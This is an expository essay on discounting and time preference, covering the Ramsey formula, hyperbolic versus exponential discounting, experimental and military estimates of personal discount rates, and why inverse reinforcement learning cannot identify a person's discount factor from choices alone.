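# Whether an AI should adopt the time preferences of the people it serves, and how to infer those preferences from behaviour

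## What a discount rate is and where it enters an AI system

Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit next year, and would rather put off a burden than bear it today. Economists describe this tendency with a discount rate, the percentage of its value that a benefit loses, to the person choosing, for each unit of time they have to wait. An AI system that manages someone's savings, diet or working week has to weigh earlier results against later ones. It has no neutral way to do this, because giving all dates equal weight means using a discount rate of zero. The system can copy the weighting that its principals (the people or groups it acts for) show in their own choices, correct that weighting, or use a rate that its designers picked.

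Computer scientists usually work with the discount factor, written γ, which is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If the discount rate is ρ per step, then γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a yearly factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5%. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines the factor as the most one could give up today in return for one unit at a later date before the deal stops being worth making. Someone who would give up at most 95 pence today for a pound in a year has a yearly factor of 0.95. The unit of time must be stated, because a factor of 0.95 per year is mild, while 0.95 per day gives a reward a year away almost no weight.

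### Reasons for preferring sooner

A person who takes 95 pounds today over 100 pounds next year may doubt that the later payment will arrive. He may expect to be richer by then, so the money will do less for him. Or he may simply care less about next year. Only the last of these is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. Philosophers have long been suspicious of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls allows that a near advantage may count for more because it is more certain, but denies that nearness by itself justifies choosing a smaller good over a larger one.

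Economists separate these reasons with a formula that bears the name of the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning goods and services measured in money. The rate of pure time preference is δ, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much.

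HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets pure time preference at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, which gives 2.5%. It then adds 1% for catastrophic risk, an allowance for disasters and other shocks that appraisals normally leave out, for a total of 3.5% a year. At that rate, a benefit of 100 pounds thirty years away counts as about 36 pounds today. Pure time preference alone would have left it at 86, so impatience accounts for only a small part of the discounting. The same guidance discounts health benefits at only 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so the growth term drops out.

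The headline rate has since changed for reasons unrelated to impatience. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended a lower growth assumption, a higher η and a different treatment of risk, but kept pure time preference at 0.5%. The government then cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November.

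A system that copies a rate from behaviour needs to make the same separation. Suppose a woman's choices fit a rate of 3.5% a year, and an assistant treats all of it as impatience. If the assistant also calculates, separately, the chance that each plan fails and the growth of her income, it counts risk and growth twice. If her income stops growing, the part of the rate that came from growth should disappear while her impatience stays the same, but the assistant can't make that adjustment if all it has is a single rate taken from her past choices.

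### The shape of discounting

So far the rate has been the same at every delay, which is called exponential discounting. Each further step removes the same proportion of value, so a reward t steps away gets weight γᵗ. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937 for simplicity. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that he disclaimed any ethical reading of it, and that Ramsey called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible".

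Hyperbolic discounting is steep at short delays and gentle at long ones. A common version gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. Economists also use a simpler imitation, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It leaves the present at full weight and gives anything t steps later the weight βδᵗ. The factor β, which is below 1, is a single cut for not being immediate, and after that cut δ works as an ordinary exponential factor. (The letter is an unlucky clash: in Ramsey's formula δ is a rate, here it is a factor.)

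The shape of a discount function matters because it can make a person change his mind when only the date has changed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days. Offered 100 dollars now or 110 dollars tomorrow, a person with these weights compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the 100. Offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31, he compares 100/31, about 3.23, with 110/32, about 3.44, and prefers to wait for the 110. The extra day reduces the weight by half in the first case and by about 3% in the second.

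As the month passes, he intends to wait for the larger sum until the 100 dollars is nine days off, when both rewards are worth exactly 10 dollars to him. After that he prefers the smaller sum, and on the thirtieth day he takes it. These weights are implausibly steep, since they make 100 dollars a month away worth about 3 dollars today, but with these two sums any k above 0.1 per day produces the same reversal. Quasi-hyperbolic weights produce it too. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per day, the smaller and larger sums are worth 52 and 56 dollars a month ahead, but 100 and 76 dollars once the smaller one is available immediately.

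An exponential discounter never does this. For the pair that starts today, he compares 100 with 110γ. For the later pair, he compares 100γ³⁰ with 110γ³¹, and the common factor γ³⁰ cancels. He therefore waits in both cases if his daily γ is above 0.909, and in neither if it is below.

Economists call a person's preferences time-consistent if he ranks two future plans the same way now and when their time comes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that only exponential discounting has this property. He asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a consumption plan will stick to it, if everything else turns out as expected. How a person trades a reward at delay t against one at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio of their weights. As the date approaches, t shrinks, and the ratio for a shorter delay applies. To rule out a reversal in his ranking, whatever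 the rewards, the ratio must be the same at every delay. If that ratio is γ, the weight at delay t must be γᵗ. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person keeps the plan he made in 1956.

A man who halves the value of everything with each day of delay is perfectly time consistent, and so is a man who does not discount at all, so the theorem is not an argument for patience. It also applies only to weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz's champagne drinker values a bottle on 26 September because that is his birthday. The date stays fixed as time passes, so his preference need not change.

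Experimenters often ask about the near pair and the distant pair in one sitting, so the answers alone can't show that a person's preferences change over time. Someone might take 100 dollars today over 120 in a week, but choose 120 in a year and a week over 100 in a year. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that if he still wants to wait when the year is up, he has not reversed his preference. Inferring a reversal from his answers requires assuming that he would answer today's question the same way next year. When experimenters did invite people back, a substantial number answered differently. The 100/110 example therefore shows what hyperbolic weights imply for a person who keeps applying them afresh. That a person does this is a stronger claim than that his answers on one day fit a hyperbola.

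### Discounting inside an AI system

In reinforcement learning, a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually set up its task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each step a number for how good it is at the moment it occurs. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The last part of the specification is the discount factor, γ. The agent's goal is to maximise the reward of the first step, plus γ times that of the second, plus γ² times that of the third, and so on.

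*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with hyperbolic weights in place of γ. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If it buys the membership, it can then exercise (−16) and later enjoy the benefits (30), or it can go home. When a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), the full plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. The best policy therefore depends on which moment's evaluation counts, and predicting what the agent will do requires knowing whether it foresees its own change of mind.

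Exponential discounting avoids the difficulty, and most of the field uses it. A typical value is γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as a hundred steps with no discounting. Engineers therefore speak of an effective horizon of 100 steps. It is no cliff edge: a reward at step 100 still has 37% of its weight. (Hyperbolic weights have no such horizon, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit.)

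The annual discount rate implied by a γ of 0.99 depends on the length of a step. If one step is a year, the rate is about 1%, lower than the British government's. If one step is a day, a reward a year away keeps 0.99³⁶⁵ of its value, or about 2.6%, which is a discount rate of roughly 3,800% a year. An assistant that used this rate to plan a person's health or pension would ignore almost all the later benefits that make planning worthwhile. To discount at 3% a year in daily steps, a designer would need a γ of about 0.99992, which gives an effective horizon of 34 years. Many of the reasons designers choose a particular γ have little to do with anyone's patience.

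Discounting enters a second time when the system has to find out what its principal wants. Writing down a reward function for a person's life is hard, and one alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, the program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices. A standard model assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but sometimes slip at random. Which action is better depends partly on its future consequences, so the model includes a discount function. As Skalse and Abate note, most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, although much behavioural research finds that hyperbolic curves describe people better.

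### Three rates

A system that learns from a person and then acts for him involves three discount rates, which may differ: the person's own rate, if one number can describe it; the rate assumed in the behavioural model used to infer his preferences; and the rate the AI uses when it acts.

Suppose an evening course takes a man 10 units of effort now and brings a benefit a year later that he will value at 12 when it arrives. His yearly discount factor is 0.8, so the benefit is worth 9.6 to him today and he declines. An IRL program that assumes a factor of 0.95 would wrongly infer from his refusal that he will value the benefit at less than about 10.5 when it arrives. An assistant that has the true figure of 12 and acts on his factor of 0.8 leaves him unenrolled, as he would choose. If it acts on 0.95 instead, it values the benefit at 11.4 today and enrols him. An assistant that has learned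 the false figure and acts on 0.95 leaves him unenrolled, so it matches his behaviour even though it is wrong about how much he values the benefit.

A person's discount rate is a fact about him that has to be measured. His choices between money now and money later are one source of evidence, but even unlimited data on his everyday behaviour might not identify the rate, because a different rate combined with different wants might explain the same behaviour. Errors in the assumed rate may distort the preferences the AI learns, or may cancel out when the AI acts on the same mistaken rate. Someone must also decide which rate the AI should act on, and that decision is partly ethical. If Rawls is right that getting a lesser good sooner is no reason to prefer it, an assistant that copies a person's impatience helps him make a mistake, but one that corrects it overrules him about his own life. A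 man who plans to wait for 110 dollars and then takes the 100 has given his assistant two conflicting instructions, and somebody has to decide which one counts. A family or a country contains many people with different rates, and one plan has to serve them all. Language models already give advice about money, health and careers, and their recommendations weight the future in some way, whether or not anyone chose that weighting.

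## Estimating a discount rate from choices between sooner and later rewards

To measure a person's discount rate, economists and psychologists usually offer him a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and vary the amounts until he does not mind which he gets. If he is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 120 dollars in a year, his yearly discount factor γ is 100/120, or about 0.83, and his discount rate is 20%. Economists can also calculate a rate from a purchase. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives the example of a shopper who is indifferent between a cheaper appliance and one that costs 100 dollars more but saves 20 dollars of electricity a year for ten years. His discount rate is 15.1%, the rate at which those savings are worth 100 dollars today.

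A single choice gives only a bound on a person's discount rate. Choosing 100 dollars now over 120 in a year implies an annual rate of at least 20%, but it could be 25% or 500%. Experimenters therefore often use a price list, in which one option stays fixed while the other changes from row to row. The two rows between which the person switches give a lower and an upper bound on the rate. Another method, the matching task, asks the person how many dollars in a year would be as good as 100 dollars now.

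Researchers repeat the question for several delays and fit a discount function to the answers. Suppose the man above also says that 300 dollars in ten years would be as good as 100 now. That answer implies a discount rate of about 11.6% a year, against 20% for the one-year question, so no single exponential curve fits both. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt) fits both exactly, with k = 0.2 per year. Real answers rarely fit a curve exactly, so researchers usually allow for random errors and choose the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

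### How widely the estimates vary

Frederick and colleagues tabulated 42 studies from 1978 to 2002. The estimated annual discount rates ranged from −6% (people who would rather wait) to infinity, and the range did not narrow in later studies. Most were well above market interest rates.

Some of this spread comes from converting short delays into yearly rates. A man who takes 38 dollars today over 40 dollars next week gives up 5% of the money, perhaps because he can't be bothered to wait for two dollars. Compounded over 52 weeks, his choice implies a rate of at least 1,300% a year. The studies in the table with the highest rates mostly used delays of days or weeks. One with delays of 3 to 29 days produced rates of 3,678% and up, while a study that asked about delays of 5 to 20 years produced rates of 14% to 25%.

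The wording of the question also strongly affects the estimate. When Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as 100 dollars today, the median answer was 10,000 dollars, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as 100 dollars in thirty years, which in principle measures the same thing, the median answer was 50 dollars, or about 2% a year. In another experiment, Loewenstein asked students to name a price for a 100-dollar restaurant voucher. Those who could use it at once and those who had to wait six months offered about the same, which implies almost no discounting. But when he asked the waiting group what they would pay to have it immediately, they offered 10 dollars, and the other group wanted 23 dollars to accept the delay. The students seem to have cared about the six months mainly when the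 question drew attention to them.

The options in a price list influence people's choices. People who first see a choice between 100 dollars now and 103 next year are later more willing to wait for 120 than people who first see 100 against 140. A list that only offers more money for waiting also suggests to people that they should discount.

Estimates from real purchases avoid the artificiality of these questions, but they also disagree. Researchers inferred discount rates of 17% to 20% from American purchases of air conditioners and 243% from purchases of electric water heaters. Differences in patience are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Buyers may not have known how much an efficient heater would save, or may not have believed the label. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore instead studied workers who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, and so risk a shorter life in exchange for income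 now. They estimated a discount rate of about 11% on future years of life. Using the same data and other statistical methods, they later estimated about 2%, and then a range of 1% to 14%.

### What else goes into the 20%

The calculation that turned 100 and 120 dollars into 20% assumes linear utility, meaning that an extra dollar is equally valuable whatever the amount. If each further dollar adds less utility, the estimate is too high. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, indifference means √100 = γ√120, or 10 = 10.95γ. The man's same answer now gives a factor γ of 0.913 and a rate of about 9.5%, less than half the original figure.

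To correct for this, researchers need to know how curved his utility is, which they can estimate by offering him gambles. A person with square-root utility values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at only 25 dollars, because half of √100 is 5, and 5 is the square root of 25. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) used experiments to measure attitudes to both risk and delay among adults in Denmark. The subjects were generally averse to risk, and estimating the two attitudes jointly gave discount rates significantly lower than those in previous studies and closer to what economists would consider reasonable.

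The correction to 9.5% assumes that a person weighs the 100 or 120 dollars on its own, as if he had nothing else. If he instead adds the prize to savings of 50,000 dollars, he is comparing √50,100 with √50,120. The curve is almost straight between those amounts, so his rate would still be 20%. Frederick and colleagues think people may well consider the prize on its own, and cite a study by Gretchen Chapman that measured the curvature separately and found much lower rates for utility than for dollars.

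Doubt about payment also pushes the estimate up. If the man thinks there is a 5% chance that the experimenter will never pay the 120 dollars, then on average he expects 114, and with linear utility his rate is 14%. Instructions to treat the payment as certain may not help much. In one questionnaire, people imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and said what later sum would make up for the wait. The respondents, who had lived through three-digit inflation, gave answers that implied rates of 9% to 60%. Frederick and colleagues suspect that such considerations might explain the answers entirely, without any pure time preference.

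Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma found that people were less likely to choose the sooner reward when both rewards were uncertain. When they offered one group 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, 82% took the 100. When they offered another group a 50% chance of 100 florins immediately or a 50% chance of 110 in a month, only 39% chose the earlier option. People may prefer immediate money largely because they can't be sure of getting the later money.

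Inflation also biases the estimate upward unless the experimenter corrects for it. If prices rise 3% a year, 120 dollars next year buys what about 116.50 dollars buys today. Expected changes in income can bias the estimate in either direction. A student who will soon earn a salary has more use for 100 dollars now than next year, so he looks more impatient than he is, while a man about to retire on a small pension looks more patient than he is. This is the growth term of Ramsey's formula applied to one person. Anticipation lowers the estimate, because a person may postpone a holiday just to enjoy looking forward to it. People who get used to what they have, and so want their consumption to keep rising, also seem more patient than they are.

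Together, these biases can account for most of a measured discount rate. The man who is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 120 dollars in a year might have square-root utility, see a 5% chance that the later payment won't arrive, and expect 3% inflation. The later payment is then worth 0.95 × √116.50, or 10.25, to him, against 10 for the immediate one, which leaves a pure time preference of about 2.5% a year. None of these assumptions is extreme, and an 8% chance of non-payment would make the estimate negative.

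### Money that can be borrowed and saved

A deeper difficulty is that people can spend money at a different time from when they receive it. Suppose a woman can save at 4% and borrow at 10%. However impatient she is, she should choose 120 dollars in a year over 100 now, because she can borrow 100 today, spend it, repay 110 out of the 120 and keep 10. She should also choose 100 now over 103 in a year, even if she is very patient, because she could save the 100 and have 104. Her choices depend on her impatience only when the later sum is between 104 and 110 dollars. A discount rate fitted to her choices would therefore fall between 4% and 10%, and would mostly reflect the interest rates available to her.

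If someone can borrow and save freely at a single interest rate, his choices between sooner and later rewards show only that rate. Treating it as his discount rate gives an estimate that is too high if he is more patient than the market and too low if he is less patient. People without access to cheap credit look more impatient. For example, a man who pays 25% on a credit card debt does better to take 100 dollars now and reduce the debt than to wait a year for 120, even if he cares about next year as much as this one.

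Most people in experiments do not seem to reason this way. If they did, measured rates would cluster around market interest rates, but they are much higher. As Frederick and colleagues point out, a lack of credit can't explain why someone with several thousand dollars in an account paying 4% would prefer 100 dollars today to 150 in a year. He may be impatient, distrust the offer, or never connect the question with his savings. The evidence on income is mixed. Jerry Hausman's study of air conditioners found an implied rate of 39% for households with incomes under 10,000 dollars and 8.9% for those with 25,000 to 35,000, as one would expect if poorer buyers could not borrow. But when Douglas Houston asked people about a hypothetical energy-saving device, income made no significant difference to their discount rates.

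### Two choices by American soldiers

The natural way to avoid small stakes and doubtful payments is to study a large choice that people made for real. In the early 1990s, the United States was shrinking its armed forces and paid people to leave. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied more than 65,000 people who had to choose between a lump sum and a series of yearly payments. A sergeant with nine years of service could have 22,283 dollars at once or 3,714 dollars a year for eighteen years. At the interest rate of the time, about 7%, the yearly payments had a present value of about 37,000 dollars, if the first one came after a year.

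The two offers were generally equal in value at a discount rate of about 17.5%, so only someone with a higher rate should have taken the lump sum. More than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took it. Their choices saved the government $1.7 billion. Pleeter and Warner estimated individual rates between zero and over 30%, which varied with factors including education, age and number of dependants.

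The stakes were high, and probably few people doubted that the government would pay. But the other confounds still affected the choice. The payments did not rise with prices, and inflation had averaged 4.2% over the four preceding years, so a break-even rate of 17.5% was about 13% in real terms. The people choosing were also about to lose their salaries.

John Warner later compared this choice with a second one. Between 2001 and 2007, soldiers in their fifteenth year of service could take $30,000 in cash and a less generous pension, or forgo the cash for a better pension. In *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017) put the average real discount rate at 5.7% in this later choice (4.3% for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel), against 12% to 13% in the earlier one. They explain the difference by saying that the government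 announced the departures of the 1990s suddenly and during a recession, so many of those leaving may have lacked the savings to get through a spell without work. The later choice involved no change of career. Many of the soldiers making it were also putting part of their pay into a savings plan that returned 3% to 5% a year, with no government contribution, which suggests that even 5.7% may be too high for them.

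The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap may be a real difference in patience. But the armed forces probably didn't become twice as patient in ten years. Someone who fears that he can't pay next month's rent has a good reason to want the money now, and that reason disappears when he finds a job.

### Effort in place of money

If money is a poor instrument because people can save and borrow it, experimenters can use choices about work instead, since a person who agrees to an hour of work next Tuesday can't save or lend that hour. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) followed people over several dates as they decided when to do tedious work, and ran a companion experiment with money. They found very little time inconsistency in the choices about money, but significant present bias (extra weight on whatever is immediate, or a quasi-hyperbolic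 β below 1) in the choices about work.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, measured present bias over both effort and money in a single online experiment. Over three days, participants decided how many jobs of typing out strings of characters they would do, at wages of 1 to 9 pence a job, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one. Each additional job was longer than the last, so it made sense to stop somewhere in the middle. The effort came sooner when participants chose work for the same day rather than a later one. Everyone received all their earnings on the third day, so the money came sooner after decisions made that day than after earlier decisions.

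People signed up for 14% fewer typing tasks when the work was for the same day. The estimates of β for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, so an hour's work today felt as unpleasant as roughly an hour and twenty minutes tomorrow. For money the estimates were between 0.95 and 1.09, statistically indistinguishable from no bias. But this is an average, and about as many people gave extra weight to later money as to immediate money. Cerrone and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai and others (2021) that found the same pattern in studies where people divide a budget between dates. Present bias was often insignificant on average in the studies that used money and significant in those that used effort.

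Even the estimates for effort may understate present bias. Experimenters usually ask many questions and then carry out one randomly chosen answer, as Cerrone and colleagues did, so a person who agrees to work today knows that he will probably not have to. Reddinger (2025) had people divide thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. This fits Keren and Roelofsma's finding, as people in both studies cared most about immediacy when the outcome was certain.

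A man can be perfectly consistent over time in his choices about money and still put off his tax return every evening, so a present-bias parameter (β) estimated from cash payments would not predict the delay.

### When the comparison is hard

All the corrections so far assume that a person knows what the options are worth to him and that his choice reveals it. But comparing 20 dollars now with 42 dollars in seven years is hard, and people may not do it well.

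The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson have shown how someone with no impatience could look like a hyperbolic discounter. He cares about the future as much as the present, but he has only a noisy impression of how much he will enjoy a later reward, and the noise grows with the delay. The noisier the impression, the less he should rely on it and the more he should rely on what such rewards are usually worth. Suppose the usual value is zero, the true values of rewards vary around it with variance v, and the noise at delay t has variance st. By standard statistics, he should then multiply his impression by v/(v + st), which equals the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt) with k = s/v. If each year of delay adds noise with a fifth of the variance of the true values, k is 0.2, and on average he will treat 120 units of enjoyment in one year, or 300 in ten, like 100 now. The man at the start of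 this section gave the same answers in dollars.

Whether his discounting is then a preference depends partly on how we define "preference". He is not making a mistake, given what he can foresee. But a better forecast would change his choice without changing anything he cares about, which one would not expect if the choice came from pure time preference.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested for such difficulty with a task that kept the arithmetic but removed the delay. In the ordinary version, people chose between about 40 to 52 dollars at a later date, up to seven years away, and smaller sums paid earlier. In the other version, which they call an atemporal mirror, the experimenters shrank the larger sum by 4% for each month of delay in the original question and paid the remainder immediately. Fifty dollars shrunk twelve times is 50 × 0.96¹², or about 30.60 dollars.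 Because nobody has to wait, patience should not affect the valuation, and any other answer is an error that loses the participant money.

People still valued the mirrors hyperbolically. They put too low a value on sums shrunk a few times and too high a value on sums shrunk many times, much as people in ordinary experiments seem very impatient over weeks and fairly patient over years. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers, they got a β of 0.85 instead of the correct value of 1. Researchers would ordinarily take a β of 0.85 as strong evidence of present bias. Difficulty therefore raises the estimated rate for short delays and lowers it for long ones.

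Of the 500 people who did both versions, those who made larger errors with the mirrors tended to discount real delays more hyperbolically (correlation 0.34). In a separate group of 645, people who were confident that they had chosen what was best for them discounted almost exponentially, and the hyperbolic pattern came mainly from those who had doubts. The pattern grew stronger when the experimenters described the sums or dates with complicated expressions. In related work, Enke and Graeber found that people who are unsure of their choices between earlier and later payments are much more likely to follow expert advice.

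Researchers dispute how much mirrors can show. The design comes from Oprea's earlier experiment on lotteries, which Banki and others criticised in 2025. Oprea replied that part of the criticism refutes claims he had not made, and that he had argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries. That exchange is about risk, but one worry also applies to time. Some participants may not have understood that a mirror pays immediately, or may have answered both versions with the same careless rule. If so, the similarity between their answers would be weaker evidence of how people handle real delays when they are paying attention. The other results in *Complexity and Time*, on doubt and on complicated wording, do not depend on the mirrors. However, a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the differences between people. Noise in both measures must hide some of the connection,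 but real differences in taste could still explain much of the remaining variation.

The mirrors do not show that present bias is an illusion either. Enke and colleagues recommend a test that difficulty does not distort, which compares a choice between today and six months from now with a choice between six and twelve months from now. Both choices involve the same delay and the same arithmetic, so a person who is more impatient in the first is responding to immediacy. Difficulty can still distort estimates of β inferred from the overall shape of the discount curve. The effort experiments have a similar safeguard, because participants make choices about the same work both in advance and on the day.

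### What a measured rate can be taken to mean

A measured discount rate describes how someone traded one kind of reward against another over certain delays, given the money they had and what they believed at the time. Such a rate can help predict other behaviour. Enke and colleagues list studies in which rates measured with money correlate with savings, education, exercise and food choice. Frederick and colleagues are more sceptical. Victor Fuchs found no correlation between people's answers to questions such as "1,500 dollars now or 4,000 in five years?" and whether they smoked, wore seat belts or went to the dentist. Other researchers found only weak correlations between a person's discount rates for money and for health. These findings need not conflict, since a measure can help predict the average behaviour of thousands of people and still predict one person's behaviour poorly. An assistant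 would therefore be guessing if it applied a rate measured with money to one person's diet.

To interpret a discount rate as impatience, an experimenter has to measure how curved the person's utility is, make the later payment as trustworthy as the earlier one, use a reward that the person can't borrow against, and check whether the person gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Hardly any study does all of this, and when researchers have made even one of these corrections, the estimated rate has often dropped sharply. Pure time preference is therefore probably lower for most people than the headline estimates suggest, though the results on effort make it hard to believe that it is zero for everyone.

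Under a US law for the financial year 2016, retiring soldiers may exchange part of their pension for a lump sum, which the Department of Defense must calculate using the "average personal discount rates" of military personnel. A higher rate gives a smaller payment. A pension of 10,000 dollars a year for twenty years converts to about 117,500 dollars at the 5.7% of the later military study, and to about 73,800 at the 12.2% that Horowitz and colleagues derive from the departures of the 1990s. The department chose 6.99%, based on corporate bond yields plus roughly four percentage points, which gives about 106,000 dollars. If it had used 12.2%, retirees with secure pensions would have received some 32,000 dollars less because an earlier group of soldiers had needed cash in a recession.

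## Why everyday behaviour does not reveal the rate

An experimenter who offers someone 100 dollars now or 120 in a year knows both sums and both dates. An assistant that learns from a man's everyday behaviour may have a record of which evenings he did his accounts, but not of how much he dislikes the work or how much he values having it done. It has to infer both of these, along with his discount rate, from the same choices.

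Economists study this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, which means a series of choices among a few options where each choice affects the situation in which the person makes the next one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this work with IRL and show that the standard models in the two fields lead to the same formula for behaviour. It starts from the long-run value of an action, usually written Q:

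Q = reward now + γ × expected value of the situation that follows

The value of a situation is everything the person can expect from then on, discounted in the same way. When someone does not take the action with the highest Q, economists put it down to reasons that the observer can't see, such as a headache or a phone call, and add a random term to the value of each action. IRL researchers often assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. With the usual assumption about the random terms, both routes make the probability of an action proportional to e^Q, if rewards are in units that match the size of the randomness. For someone who accepts an offer with probability p and otherwise declines it, this gives

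log(p/(1 − p)) = Q(accept) − Q(decline)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of accepting, which is 0 at 50%, about −1 at 27% and about +1 at 73%. An observer with unlimited data could learn the log-odds exactly, and therefore the difference between the two Qs. But each Q is the sum of a present reward and a discounted future reward, and many different pairs give the same sum.

### A task that someone accepts 27% of the time

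Suppose a colleague regularly offers a woman a task that takes effort c now and brings her a benefit b one step later. Declining brings nothing, so her log-odds of accepting are −c + γb, where γ is her discount factor. She accepts 27% of the time, which makes the log-odds about −1. She may be patient, with hard work and a large benefit, since c = 10, b = 10 and γ = 0.9 give −10 + 9 = −1. Or she may be impatient, with easier work and a smaller benefit, since c = 4, b = 6 and γ = 0.5 give −4 + 3 = −1. Any γ and any b will fit if c = γb + 1. Watching her answer the same offer another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of how often she accepts, but would not show which explanation is right.

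The two explanations predict different behaviour if the later benefit rises by 2 and everything else stays the same. If she is patient, her log-odds of accepting rise by 1.8, to 0.8, and she accepts 69% of the time. If she is impatient, they rise by 1.0, to 0, and she accepts 50% of the time. Over fifty further offers, she would accept about 34 if patient and about 25 if impatient, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the two cases apart.

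Some predictions don't depend on γ. If the work became easier and its cost fell by 1, both explanations predict a rise to 50%. Rawat and Rust cite results identifying whole classes of questions that have the same answer under every explanation that fits the data. An assistant therefore doesn't need her discount rate to predict whether she will say yes more often if it helps with the work, but it does need the rate to predict how she will respond to a larger reward next year.

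### Any discount factor fits

The problem extends beyond one small example. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, proved that choices alone never identify the discount factor in models of this kind. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) restates the result. Suppose the reward of one reference action is zero in every situation. Then, for any pattern of choice probabilities in any number of situations, and any discount factor γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the pattern perfectly.

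The idea of the proof is easiest to see when there is a last date, because one can work backwards from it. Suppose a pianist decides on Monday whether to practise and on Tuesday whether to play in public. Not practising and not playing both have a reward of zero. He plays 73% of the time if he has practised and 27% if he hasn't. Nothing follows Tuesday, so the log-odds of playing equal its reward, which is +1 after practice and −1 without it. In this model, a choice between an option worth q and an option worth zero is worth log(1 + e^q) in advance. This is slightly more than the better option, because he can pick whichever suits him on the day. Tuesday's choice is worth 1.31 after practice and 0.31 without it, so practising raises its value by exactly 1.

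He practises on 27% of Mondays, so Monday's log-odds are −1. These log-odds equal the discounted gain on Tuesday minus the unknown disutility of practising, d, so γ × 1 − d = −1 and d = 1 + γ. The disutility is 1.9 if γ is 0.9, 1.5 if γ is 0.5, and 1 if he cares nothing about Tuesday (γ = 0). Each of these pairs of values reproduces his behaviour on both days.

A longer problem repeats the same procedure. The analyst picks a γ, finds rewards that match the choices on the last date, works out what each situation is worth on that date, and moves one date back. The future part of every Q is then a known number, so she can always set the present reward to make up the difference. The rewards may differ between dates, which will matter below. When there is no last date, Abbring and Daljord solve for all the values at once, with the same outcome.

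*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the solutions in one line:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here π_t(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s at date t, s′ is the situation that follows, and E means the expected value. The function ν gives the value of each situation, and the analyst may choose it freely as long as it is zero after the last date. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability, and γ disappears from the formula. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. For the woman with the task, it gives −1.31 for accepting and −0.31 for declining. These numbers are not a plausible description of what she wants, but no record of her choices in the same circumstances can refute them.

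More data of the same kind therefore does not help. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a model of route preferences trained on 110 million Google Maps trips. Even that many trips would not be enough to identify γ unless the analyst already knew something about the rewards.

In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) show that a model with 100 possible situations is 101 restrictions short of identifying both the rewards and the discount factor. Fixing the reward of a reference action in each situation supplies 100 of these, and the discount factor requires one more. Even the first 100 are assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that it may be reasonable to give an outside option, such as declining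 an offer, an immediate reward of zero. But if a woman feels guilty each time she declines, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits her choices perfectly.

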